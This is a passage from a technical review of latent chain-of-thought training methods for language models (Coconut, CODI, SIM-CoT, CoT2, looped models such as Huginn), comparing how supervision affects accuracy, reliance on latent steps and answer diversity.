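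GPT-2 with written steps switched in 72.5% of cases. The best Coconut checkpoint switched in 16.6%, CODI in 3.8% and a model trained to answer immediately in 0.3%. This bears on an open question about the bypass. A model that ignored its latent steps but followed the links inside its layers would notice that the chain now led to boompus. Coconut usually did not, which suggests that on many problems it relies on a cue. (The edited graphs may look unfamiliar to the model, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. But on 345 problems where they could make both kinds of edit, a late Coconut checkpoint stayed 96.8% accurate when the edit left the answer alone and fell to 20.9% when it changed the answer.)

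Over Coconut's second and third training stages, its ordinary accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of answers that followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. To test whether the new stage or simply longer training caused this drop, Jin and colleagues extended the second stage by six epochs. The drop then came six epochs later, which suggests that the new stage caused it. The drop was largest for problems with three-link chains, which lose their last written step when the third stage begins.

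They then restored some supervision by training each latent vector that replaced a written step to predict, through the output layer, the first token of the category that step had reached. At the end of training, 30% of answers followed the edit, compared with 10% in an otherwise identical run without it, and ordinary accuracy was also higher. The share of answers that followed the edit still fell when the written steps were removed, and it ended well below that of the model that writes them.

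More supervision reduced a shortcut in these runs, with the method held fixed. Jin and colleagues did not count candidates, so they did not test whether it also reduced diversity.

In their arithmetic experiments, they trained two Coconut models with the same supervision and training schedule, one to answer problems with a number and the other to choose between two numbers. As training went on, replacing all the latent vectors with noise of the same length changed the first model's answers more and more often, and the second model's less and less. The format of the answer may therefore affect dependence on latent steps as much as the supervision does, although the wrong options may also have contributed by giving the second model extra information.

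### Supervising the sequence and supervising each state

In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues examine what information a training signal gives the model, rather than treating supervision strength as a single scale. They start from outcome supervision, in which the model learns only from the final answer. They divide process supervision, which is any training that also uses the written solution, into two parts.

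Trajectory supervision requires the sequence of latent steps so far to help the model predict what comes next in the written solution. In Coconut's stages, for example, the model has to write the third equation after two latent steps.

Space supervision concerns the content of each latent step, and it comes in two forms. Geometric matching pulls the vector towards a fixed target, the average embedding of the tokens in the corresponding written step. With $z_k$ for a latent step and $\bar e_k$ for that average, the loss is

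$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=\|z_k-\bar e_k\|^2$$

Reconstruction uses a step loss like SIM-CoT's, in which a decoder has to write out the step from the vector.

Chen and colleagues classify Coconut as process supervision, while Cui and colleagues call its supervision weak. Both descriptions fit, because the model is trained to predict most of the written solution at first and only the answer by the end, as in outcome supervision. The loss of responsiveness that Jin and colleagues observed happens during this transition.

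### Why the answer alone teaches so little

Chen and colleagues first trained GPT-2 with six latent steps on arithmetic answers alone. The better of two versions scored 18.3%, against 18.7% for a model with no latent steps. Latent steps also made little difference with Llama (33.8% with them and 33.0% without) and on PrOntoQA, where the models with and without them both scored 78.6%.

They offer two reasons. The first is that the training signal fades along the chain. For each latent step they measured the size of the gradient,

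$$G(t)=\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_t}\right\|$$

which indicates how strongly a change in that vector would alter the error. The first latent step had most of it, and steps two to six had little. Validation loss improved early in training, then stopped improving and eventually got worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model loads its work onto the first step and never learns to use the others.

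Some of that imbalance would exist in any chain of this kind, because changing the first vector also changes every later one. The first vector's gradient therefore sums its effects along many paths to the answer, while the sixth vector can affect the answer only directly. The uneven gradients are consistent with a model that neglects its later steps, but they don't prove that it does.

The other reason is that the hidden states drift under answer-only training. Chen and colleagues projected the states onto a few main directions of variation, followed them from epoch to epoch, and found that they moved steadily away from the region where the embeddings of written steps lie. Drift is not necessarily harmful, since Cui and colleagues and others describe freedom from language as the appeal of latent reasoning. But here it came with no gain in accuracy, so the model had evidently not found a better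 representation of its own.

In staged training, however, the gradients jump each time a latent step replaces a written one, because the model must now predict the next equation from a vector it has only just begun to use. Accuracy on arithmetic rises to 31.2%. It reaches only 18.7% when latent steps are added gradually without any written solution, so the gain comes from the written steps rather than the gradual schedule alone.

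Chen and colleagues clear the optimizer's running averages of past gradients at the start of each stage. Without that reset, staged training reaches 24.7% accuracy instead of 31.2%. This 6.5-point difference has nothing to do with supervision, so it is a reason for caution about any comparison between methods with different training code.

### Matching a target or reconstructing a step

The central experiment combines each kind of space supervision with answer-only and with staged training. All the models are GPT-2, and accuracy on arithmetic is in per cent:

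| Training | No target for each step | Geometric matching | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 18.3 | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| Staged | 31.2 | 23.2 | 34.9 |

For comparison, GPT-2 scores 18.7% when it answers directly and 43.1% when it writes its steps.

Geometric matching and reconstruction both tie each latent step to a particular written step, so both are strong supervision by Cui and colleagues' definition. Adding matching to staged training lowers the score by eight points, while adding reconstruction raises it by almost four. Reconstruction reaches 39.1% with two latent steps per written step instead of one. Chen and colleagues list no result for staged training alone with two, so some of that further gain may come from the extra latent steps.

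Part of the problem with matching is that averaging discards the order of the tokens. The steps 12/4=3 and 12/3=4 contain the same tokens in a different order, so they have the same average embedding, and a vector that matched it perfectly would not reveal whether the result was 3 or 4. To measure the effect of averaging, Chen and colleagues gave the model the exact averages of the correct written steps instead of training it to produce them. It scored 41.2%, slightly below a model that writes its own steps and sometimes gets them wrong, even though the last correct step usually contains the answer. Averaging therefore loses a good deal of information. The model trained to match the averages scored only 23.2%, which suggests that it also does not learn to produce them accurately.

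Reconstruction does not help without the stages. Answer-only training with reconstruction scores 18.2%, no better than without it. Chen and colleagues think the model stores enough in each vector for the decoder to reconstruct the step, but still computes the answer some other way. The SIM-CoT loss also leaves this possible, because it trains the model to store each step but does not ensure that the model uses it.

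Chen and colleagues classify CoLaR as geometric matching and SIM-CoT as reconstruction. If that is right, Cui and colleagues' strong-supervision category contains two methods whose training signals have opposite effects on accuracy. The difference between the methods would also help explain Cui and colleagues' diversity results. CoLaR, whose vectors must approximate a particular target, lost most of its diversity on GPT-2. SIM-CoT, whose vectors can contain anything else as long as the decoder can recover the step, was about as diverse as CODI. The kind of supervision may therefore matter as much as its strength. However, Chen and colleagues did not count candidates, so the link between geometric matching and low diversity is still a guess.

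CoLaR also only loosely resembles their version of geometric matching. It uses scaled sums instead of averages, groups of tokens instead of whole steps, and a predicted distribution instead of a single point. It also learns to predict a token from each group, which gives it some of the benefit of reconstruction. The harm from matching may also be partly specific to GPT-2, the only model in the table above. In the comparisons by Li and colleagues, CoLaR scored far below Coconut on GPT-2 (11.1% to 36.5%), but slightly above it on Llama (42.2% to 40.0%) and far above it on a small Qwen model (29.6% to 15.7%).

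SIM-CoT's step loss can raise or lower accuracy depending on the size of the decoder that reconstructs the written steps during training. Wei and colleagues tested three decoder sizes, with the same steps as targets. On the one-billion-parameter Llama, the CODI baseline reached 52.7%. A decoder of the same size as the model raised accuracy to 56.1%, while decoders of three and eight billion parameters lowered it to 50.4% and 50.0%. The researchers suspect that the larger decoders represent text differently, so the smaller model has trouble producing vectors that suit them.

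### How much of the written step survives in the vector

Chen and colleagues explain these results with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a latent step $z$ and a written step $s$, it is

$$I(z;s)=H(s)-H(s\mid z)$$

where $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about the written step beforehand and $H(s\mid z)$ is what remains once the vector is known. If eight equations are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits. A vector that narrows them down to two leaves one bit, so it carries two bits of information about the step.

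Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty exactly for vectors of this size, but a probe can put a ceiling on it. Chen and colleagues froze the trained models, collected their latent vectors and trained a separate network to write out each step from its vector. The average loss of this network can't fall below $H(s\mid z)$. Because $H(s)$ is the same for every model on the same data, a lower loss means that the probe has found more information. They trained one probe on the vectors of all the models together so that each faced the same test. These are the losses for a small transformer probe:

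| Training | No target for each step | Geometric matching | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.824 | 1.049 | 0.775 |
| Staged | 0.722 | 1.097 | 0.375 |

Two other probe designs ranked the six models in the same order. In all six models, recovery of the written step declined from the first latent step to the sixth, and it declined least under reconstruction.

Staged training with reconstruction has both the lowest loss and the highest accuracy, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the information kept in the vectors limits reasoning accuracy. The other results fit this conclusion less well. Staged training with geometric matching has the highest loss of the six in the table, but its accuracy of 23.2% is third best, five points above answer-only training with reconstruction, whose vectors contain more of the written step. Recoverable information and accuracy are clearly related,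 but more loosely than a strict limit would imply.

The main probe also favours models trained with reconstruction, which learn to produce vectors from which a GPT-2 decoder can write the step. The probe is a GPT-2 decoder doing the same task, so a low loss shows that the training worked but is weaker evidence that recoverable text is what makes a latent step useful. The small difference between 0.824 and 0.775 for the answer-only models is more surprising. If reconstruction without stages had filled the vectors with written steps that the model then ignored, the probe should have recovered them easily. It recovered only slightly more than usual, so training on the decoder loss may not have worked in the first place.

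This measure uses only one reference solution, which matters for the trade-off. In the crossword problem, a solver can begin with 10×3=30 or with 5×8=40. If a vector held both steps equally, with no sign of which comes first in the dataset, the probe would have one bit of uncertainty about the written step, compared with none if the vector held only the reference step. Training that maximises this kind of information could therefore make a model less likely to keep alternatives, as Cui and colleagues fear. But it does not have to, because a vector can hold several candidates and also mark the reference one. Cui and colleagues' comparison of CODI and SIM-CoT suggests that, on arithmetic at least, the step loss does not reduce the number of answers.

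### Different steps or different candidates

Wei and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Cui and colleagues. They argue that weak supervision destroys diversity and that supervising each step preserves it. They found that the average distance between the latent vectors of a single problem was 28.3 in a healthy Coconut model with five latent steps, 4.2 in the one whose training had failed, and 32.8 with SIM-CoT.

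Wei and colleagues measure diversity as how much one latent step differs from the next, while Cui and colleagues count the answers a model might still give. A model whose first vector held only 4−2=2 and whose second held only 2/0.5=4 would do well on the first measure but have no alternative answers. A model could also carry the same five candidates unchanged through all six steps, which would do well only on the second measure. Stronger supervision could therefore make latent steps more distinct while reducing the number of candidates, so the two findings do not conflict.

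Step supervision doesn't always keep the latent vectors distinct, either. Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between them on 100 arithmetic problems with GPT-2. In SIM-CoT, the average similarity was 0.81 among the last three of six latent steps, compared with 0.59 among the first three. They attribute this to SIM-CoT pairing each latent step with one written step. Because 99% of the training problems have fewer than six written steps, the last latent steps usually have no target. In CODI, similarity was 0.69 among the odd-numbered steps and 0.80 among the even-numbered ones, but only 0.25 between the two groups.

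Li and colleagues call both patterns collapse, which may be too harsh for CODI. Other researchers have found that CODI's intermediate results tend to appear in every second vector, so the alternation could mean that some positions store a result and others work out the next. Two vectors can also point in nearly the same direction and still hold different numbers.

Their own method loosens the pairing, so that each latent step can correspond to several tokens of the written solution, and vice versa. It learns a set of reference vectors, called prototypes, and describes each latent step and token by how closely it resembles each prototype. The model then learns to predict the tokens' descriptions from those of the latent steps, and the reverse. Early in training, a penalty discourages matches between distant positions, so that the first latent steps line up with the beginning of the solution.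 This penalty gradually fades to zero.

On GPT-2, the method scores 44.4% on arithmetic, compared with 42.1% for SIM-CoT and 40.9% for CODI. Accuracy was highest with a moderate position penalty and fell when the penalty was stronger, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that rigid alignment does harm. But removing the penalty altogether lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point, or about seven problems out of 1,319. Removing the prototypes has a larger effect, reducing accuracy on GPT-2 to 41.7%. On Llama, the method leads SIM-CoT by about half a point.

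This is further evidence that the way training connects latent steps to the written solution matters, as well as the strength of the connection. But the evidence is about accuracy and vector similarity, and a model can improve on both without keeping more candidate answers or depending more on its latent steps.

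## Training methods that try to avoid the trade-off

One way to try to avoid both the shortcuts of weak supervision and the lost diversity of strong supervision is to keep supervision weak but change what the model is trained on at each stage. Cui and colleagues tried this with Coconut. Other teams give each latent step a target that covers several solutions, or train on rewards instead of written solutions. To show that a method avoids the trade-off, researchers need to measure, on the same model, how far the answer depends on the latent steps and how many candidates those steps retain. Most of these studies measure only one.

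### Keeping early stages in Coconut's training

Ordinary Coconut never returns to a finished stage, so late practice at answering straight after the latent steps seems to override early practice at writing the remaining links. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues keep training on earlier stages, sampling data from stage $i$ in proportion to $i+1$. With six stages after the initial one, as on ProsQA, the final shares run from 1/28 for fully written solutions to 7/28 for the last stage. A four-link problem like Eva's keeps some written links in stages 0 to 3, so 10/28 of its examples (36%) would still contain written reasoning at the end of training, compared with none in ordinary Coconut.

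This change raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K-Aug from 34.09% to 41.06%, and from 24.90% to 33.48% on a version of the dataset with solutions in sentences instead of equations. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model learns more effective latent steps, but the extra practice at writing solutions may also help by itself, as it did in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode models. The gain is also not reliable. Aswal and colleagues' similar mixed-stage Coconut did much better than the ordinary version on Llama but worse on GPT-2.

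Reusing data did not remove the shortcut on ProsQA, so Cui and colleagues also changed the targets. In the early stages, the model learns to write only the next link after its latent steps. In the first stage of the Eva problem, the target is "Every zumpus is a jompus", which does not mention "gerpus". Ordinary Coconut trains the model to produce the answer at every stage, 50 times per problem in total, which gives it many chances to learn to answer directly from the question.

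Neither change gives a latent step a target of its own, so the supervision is still weak by the definition that Cui and colleagues use. (*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* counts both the old and the new targets as trajectory supervision, which can ask for the next written step or for everything that remains.) They tested each change on ProsQA with GPT-2, adding the same large noise as before. Accuracy is in per cent:

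| Training | Clean | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Coconut | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Data reuse only | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Next-step targets only | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Both | 93.6 | 4.4 |

The 97.8% noisy score for ordinary Coconut is in doubt because the paper's main comparison gives 89.0%. If 97.8% is right, data reuse alone makes the model slightly more sensitive to noise, and next-step targets alone do not. If 89.0% is right, each change alone makes it less sensitive. Either way, the noisy score collapses only when the two changes are combined. The combination also lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points, and the full drop already occurs with next-step targets alone.

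### Why only the combination collapses

Cui and colleagues interpret the drop to 4.4% as a sign that the two changes together have largely removed the shortcut. But 4.4% is far below chance, so the size of the drop does not measure how much reasoning the latent steps do.

The training data suggest another explanation. With both changes, the model has learned either to write one link or to give the answer after a latent stretch, and it must use the latent steps to determine which. If noise causes it to write a link, it may never reach an answer, because training did not show it how to continue from there. With data reuse alone, this error would be harmless, since the model has learned to write out the rest of the chain and then answer. With next-step targets alone, the late stages contain only answers, so the model would answer anyway. That would produce the pattern in the table even if the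 latent steps contributed nothing to the reasoning. Counting how many noisy outputs name either answer option would test this explanation, as would giving the model latent steps from another problem.

If the dependence is real, it is evidence against half of the trade-off, because it arose without tying any latent step to a piece of text. The other half is still open, because Cui and colleagues counted candidates only on arithmetic and nobody knows how many this ProsQA model keeps. Each question has only two options, so counting final answers would reveal little. But the model was trained to write the next link, so one could count the different categories it names after each latent step.

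### Targets that contain several paths

Gozeten and colleagues' method, CoT2, includes the alternatives in the training target. Each latent step is a mixture of token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking, but the model learns to produce particular mixtures.

In their main task, the model must put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without falling below zero. For 2, 1 and 4, the best choice is −2−1+4=1. After the first number, the running total can be 2 or −2, so the target for the first latent step gives each a probability of one half. After the second, the total can be 3, 1, −1 or −3, and each gets a quarter. The target for the last step is only the answer, 1.

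In general, the trainer chooses a budget of $B$ paths. The target probability of a state $g$ at step $t$ is the share of those paths that pass through it:

$$\alpha^{*}_{t}(g)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_B}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi \text{ is at } g \text{ at step } t\big]$$

Here $\Pi_B$ is the set of chosen paths. With $B=1$, it contains only the correct path, and the method reduces to ordinary training on written steps. When it contains every path, the targets follow a breadth-first search, so on ProsQA the target for the third step, for example, covers every category three links from the start.

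Gozeten and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch, with 32 dimensions and two layers for the number game or four for the logic tasks, which they presented as symbols instead of English. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Method | Number game | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT2, all paths | 98.9 | 93.4 | 98.0 |
| Coconut | 92.6 | 90.0 | 96.9 |
| Written steps | 84.9 | 68.5 | 82.5 |
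| Immediate answer | 68.4 | 54.9 | 73.7 |

They also measured how widely a one-layer model spread its probability in the number game with four numbers. The entropy at the four steps was 0.69, 1.37, 1.96 and 0.25 nats, equivalent to even splits over about 2, 3.9, 7.1 and 1.3 states. The targets cover up to 2, 4 and 8 states in the first three steps and one in the last. Cui and colleagues looked for this growing set of candidates in Coconut and did not find it.

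CoT2 specifies the content of every latent step at least as closely as SIM-CoT does, yet its latent steps keep more candidates as the search proceeds. Strong supervision therefore doesn't have to narrow the range of candidates. Training rewards the model for keeping as many paths as the target contains, whether that is one or eight.

In these models, width limited diversity. With 16 dimensions, a budget of 8 paths gave 67.4% accuracy, while the full 16 paths gave only 55.3%. With 24 dimensions, the full budget was best, at 96.6%. With 32 dimensions, budgets of 4, 8 and 16 all reached about 99%. Gozeten and colleagues explain this with a packing argument, in which a vector needs on the order of $B\log(v/B)$ dimensions for a decoder to recover any $B$ states out of $v$ from it despite a little noise.

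The CoT2 experiments did not remove or corrupt the latent steps. The evidence that the steps matter is that CoT2 outperformed a separately trained model that answers immediately, but Coconut had a similar advantage on ProsQA and kept it when its latent steps were removed. CoT2 is more likely to depend on its latent steps, because a network with one or two layers has little room to finish the search in a single pass. How far the result would carry over to pretrained models is unclear, since Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that training from scratch was the most favourable setting for superposition. The method also requires a list of the paths, which a short program can produce for sign choices or a graph, but not for most word problems.

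### A mixture made from one solution

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, also use mixtures of token embeddings, but they derive each mixture from a single written solution. Their method, Latent-SFT, has three steps:

1. **Compress.** An encoder, which starts as a copy of the model, reads the solution in segments of a few tokens. After each segment, the output layer turns its hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary, and these serve as the weights of the mixture.
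2. **Check for content.** The encoder and the model train together so that the model can write the rest of the solution and the answer from the question and the mixtures so far, without seeing the earlier text.
3. **Imitate.** The model learns to produce these mixtures itself. Fresh random noise perturbs the target weights each time, so the model cannot memorise them.

On GSM8K-Aug, Llama-3.2-1B scored 52.4% with about 13 latent steps per problem and 49.4% with written steps. On competition mathematics, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 79.8% on MATH-500 and 19.2% on AIME 2024 with latent steps, compared with 73.8% and 17.7% with written steps. Feeding back ordinary hidden states instead of mixtures lowered the latent-step scores to 41.1% on GSM8K-Aug, 67.8% on MATH-500 and 7.8% on AIME 2024.

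That last comparison is more informative than the ones with written reasoning. Cui and colleagues got 61.7% from the same Llama model with written steps and 55.6% with CODI, while Deng and colleagues list CODI at 13.3%. On AIME, they capped reasoning at about 4,000 tokens, and the written solutions averaged 4,016, so the written-step model probably hit the cap on many problems.

To look for parallel paths, Deng and colleagues wrote alternative solutions to each arithmetic problem and measured how many of them the latent steps supported. Support was spread over three or four solutions on average, which they take as evidence of superposition. But different solutions to one problem share many numbers. In the crossword problem, a vector that contained only 10×3=30 would support every solution that includes this step. The measured parallelism also rose when each latent step covered more tokens,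 as it would if the vectors held more of one solution. The ablations remove parts of the training but keep the latent steps at answer time, so they do not test whether the answer depends on those steps.

### A new latent chain for each attempt

In *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) train a model to produce a different latent chain on each attempt, so alternative lines of reasoning need not share a vector. They collect several correct written solutions per problem and compress each into a chain of six vectors. A network then learns to turn random noise into such a chain, updating all six vectors together over a few rounds. Some training targets blend two correct solutions to the same problem. A language model with frozen weights reads the generated chain and writes the answer.

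Kim and colleagues compared how often GPT-2 models found the right answer at least once in 512 tries, and how often in one. The table gives averages over three arithmetic test sets and three harder ones, in per cent:

| Method | Arithmetic, 512 tries | Arithmetic, 1 try | Harder, 512 tries | Harder, 1 try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 52.3 | 29.0 | 28.4 | 3.8 |
| CODI, several solutions per problem | 52.0 | 27.4 | 37.0 | 3.5 |
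| New method, one chain reused | 54.0 | 30.5 | 38.5 | 2.7 |
| New method, new chain each try | 54.7 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 2.7 |
| Written steps | 63.2 | 36.3 | 40.0 | 4.2 |

On the harder problems, the new method beats ordinary CODI by 11.4 points over 512 tries. Training CODI on several solutions, with no change to its design, closes 8.6 points of that gap. Drawing a new latent chain for each try adds only 1.3 points over reusing one chain 512 times. Most of the variety therefore comes from sampling the answer, even in a model built to vary its reasoning. Over 512 tries, an answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 40% chance of appearing at least once, so high coverage from a model that is right 3% of the time may be due in large part to luck.

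Kim and colleagues do not report an experiment that removes the latent chain. Freezing the answering model stops it from learning a new way to get from question to answer, but the trainable part that prepares its input also receives the question. That part could compute the answer directly and pass it on.

Their comparison also includes *MUX*, which starts from the trade-off described by Cui and colleagues. It trains each latent step to match a weighted mixture of the tokens in one stretch of the written solution, with weights that preserve their order. Different stretches have different targets, so the latent vectors cannot all become alike the way they did in the failed Coconut model of Wei and colleagues. *MUX* presents this as protection against shortcuts, but it rules out only those that come from such a collapse, because a vector can store its stretch perfectly and still not affect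 the answer.

Even so, *MUX* comes closest to having evidence on both sides of the trade-off. Its own probing experiments indicate that the latent steps contribute to the prediction, and it outperforms strong baselines on two search tasks. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it found the right answer within 512 tries on 78.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 76.3% for CODI and 59.7% for Coconut. It also beat both on the other five test sets. The trade-off would predict the reverse, since *MUX* has the strongest supervision of the three. However, coverage also depends on single-try accuracy, which was only 32.5% for this Coconut model.

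### Rewards instead of written solutions

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a problem many times, and training makes the choices behind correct answers more likely. That requires random choices with known probabilities, but a Coconut-style latent step is deterministic. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solve this by adding random noise to each latent step. They start from a mixture of token embeddings $h_t$, as in Soft Thinking, and feed the model $\tilde h_t$, which is $h_t$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The log-probability of that step is then

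$$\log \pi(\tilde h_t)=-\frac{\|\tilde h_t-h_t\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

The reward depends only on the final answer, so training needs no written solutions, and the chains can run to hundreds of latent steps instead of six.

They compared this with the same training on ordinary written tokens, and with a third version that adds noise to what is almost a single word's embedding. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B, trained and tested on the same kind of problem. All the models wrote their reasoning in ordinary words at test time. The one-try figures use the most probable word at each point. Scores are in per cent:

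| Training | GSM8K, 1 try | GSM8K, 32 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 96.8 | 38.0 | 82.0 |
| Written tokens | 75.9 | 94.1 | 49.1 | 78.7 |
| Single words with noise | 76.7 | 97.4 | 48.5 | 81.5 |
| Mixtures with noise | 77.2 | 97.9 | 44.5 | 82.2 |

Training on written tokens improves accuracy on a single try but reduces the number of problems the model can solve in 32 tries. Both noisy versions avoid that loss, though models trained this way solve barely more problems in 32 tries than the untrained model. Since noisy single words do nearly as well as noisy mixtures, the benefit probably comes mostly from the noise rather than from holding several words in one vector.

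Gozeten and colleagues introduced randomness differently, by drawing a few tokens at each step and averaging their embeddings. For a small model that had learned the number game from written steps, drawing three tokens at a time raised accuracy from 39.8% to 52.6%. The entropy at the second step fell from 0.75 to 0.21 nats, so the model improved by committing earlier. A model already trained on all paths had less to gain, and its accuracy on ProsQA rose from 93.4% to at most 94.2%.

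Butt and colleagues also tested their models with the latent steps left in. The models generally did better with ordinary written reasoning, with one try or 32, even when they had been trained on mixtures. The diversity preserved in training is therefore in the written solutions. As in *LatentRec*, the latent steps helped during training but weren't needed afterwards.

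## Whether the findings extend to larger models and other designs

Almost everything researchers know about what latent steps contain comes from models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. They usually fine-tuned each model on one task, with about six latent steps and a written solution for every training problem. The largest commercial models are far bigger and do many kinds of work. Some may also do hidden computation differently, by running the same layers several times at one position.

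### Small models, short problems and written solutions

Whether a model bypasses its latent steps depends on how much it can do in a single pass, and larger models can do more. Llama solves nearly twice as many arithmetic problems as GPT-2 without latent steps, so on a fixed task latent steps should become easier to bypass as models grow. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues find in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task frontier models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. A fair test of latent steps in a large model would need much harder problems than ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recommend checking that a dataset requires latent steps before studying what the model does with them.

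Training on one task may also make the vectors more orderly. A model trained only on short arithmetic problems can reserve certain positions for certain results, as CODI does. A general-purpose model might not do this, and forward chaining might then fail.

The written solutions probably matter most for readability. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging decoding results may be a by-product of training on these solutions. Vocabulary projection might not work on a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining. Liang and Pan removed parts of CODI's training loss, and their results give this warning some support.

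Model size had mixed effects over the small range tested. Forward chaining verified far fewer of Coconut's solutions on Llama than on GPT-2, but for CODI the verified share changed by at most eight percentage points. CODI on Llama also spreads its probability over many more tokens. In the other three models, the ten most likely tokens hold at least 90% of the probability on the median problem, while CODI on Llama takes about 5,000 tokens to reach that share, so a top-ten list leaves out much more of its probability.

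In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) went well beyond these conditions by training Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to switch between text and latent steps, and to use tools such as web search. On 11 benchmarks that included mathematics, medicine and search, their agents performed 10.4% better on average than the comparison agents and used 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens. Latent steps can evidently be part of a capable system that handles varied tasks.

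These latent steps are also readable. Replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding produces rough text that fits the written reasoning around it. But the training aims for exactly this. If $h$ is the hidden state, $R$ a small added network and $E(y)$ the embedding of the token that the written solution has at that point, the loss for a latent step is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\big(1-\cos(R(h),E(y))\big)+\lambda_2\,\|R(h)-E(y)\|^2$$

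A vector that minimised this loss perfectly would equal the token's embedding. The supervision is therefore strong, since each latent step is trained to match one token. This result shows that developers can train larger models to have readable latent steps, but it doesn't show that the steps stay readable when training doesn't specify what they should contain.

### Repeating layers at one position

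A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, does its extra computation without adding positions to the sequence. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, is a well-studied example with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers turn the input into vectors $e$. A block of four layers then runs $r$ times, and two closing layers prepare the prediction of the next token. With $R$ now standing for the repeated block, $C$ for the closing layers and $W$ for the output layer,

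$$s_0\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1}),\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,C(s_r)\big)$$

The state starts as random noise, and each loop receives the previous state and the original input. The model then writes a token and starts again at the next position. With 16 loops, each token passes through $2+4\times16+2=68$ layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) calls this vertical chain of thought, in contrast to Coconut, which extends the sequence. One advantage of a loop is that it needs the same amount of memory however often it runs, whereas each of Coconut's latent steps stores more data for later positions to attend to.

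Looped models also need different experiments. They have no latent positions to delete, so researchers can infer little about them from removing Coconut's latent steps. Researchers can instead reduce the number of loops. The natural control is an ordinary model with the same total number of layers, each with its own weights.

### Whether loops carry intermediate steps

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn. They gave it sums such as 2×3+1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7, and told it to answer straight away. With 16 loops, it got 19% of 2,000 such problems right. From the correctly answered problems, they selected 67 in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single-digit numbers. They then tracked how highly the model ranked each of these two numbers after every loop.

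If the loops worked like written steps, the intermediate result, 6, should rise in the ranking before the answer, 7. But both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer generally ranked higher. On most problems the two swapped ranks around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model was revising its answer using the intermediate result. Lu and colleagues left that question open and concluded that there was little evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

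The test examined only the last position of the prompt, so it could have missed a calculation done earlier. A transformer can work out 2×3 while it processes those tokens, several positions before the end, and retrieve the 6 later. One-digit calculations are also the ones a model is most likely to have memorised.

The tokens Lu and colleagues decoded also depended on the layer and the decoding method. After the fourth layer of the loop, projecting the vector directly onto the vocabulary gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while passing it through the model's closing layers first gave digits. After the first layer of the loop, direct projection gave mostly digits, and using the closing layers gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".

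Extra loops hardly improved Huginn's score on GSM8K when it answered without writing out its steps. It scored 3.11% with 4 loops, 4.93% with 32 and 4.62% with 256, even though 256 loops amount to 1,028 layers. When it wrote out its steps, it scored 24.87% under strict grading and 38.13% under more flexible grading. GPT-2, with twelve layers, scores 16.5% after training to answer such problems immediately. Huginn had no such training, so its low scores do not show how much extra loops could help a model that did.

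Looped models trained on a particular task do much better, as Xu and Sato found on graph problems. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a looped model with only seven million parameters that solves 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and keeps improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. An added connection controls how much of each update the model applies. Without it, later loops can overwrite correct intermediate deductions and even undo a finished solution. Loops can only overwrite deductions that earlier loops produced, so this is better evidence of multi-step work than anything found in Huginn. The online primer *Looped Transformers* also lists a result by Kohli and colleagues (2026), who found that looping helps models generalise to greater depths.

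Looped language models may work differently from puzzle solvers. According to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), the state after each loop can be decoded into a prediction of the same next token, and earlier loops give weaker predictions. Choosing tokens by contrasting the last loop's prediction with an earlier one raised the accuracy of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped reasoning model, from 61.88% to 73.33% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The method worked in all four families of looped models tested. The loops seem to refine a single prediction more than they carry out successive steps of a calculation, though a state that predicts the next token could also hold an intermediate result.

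### What is known about OpenAI's Astra

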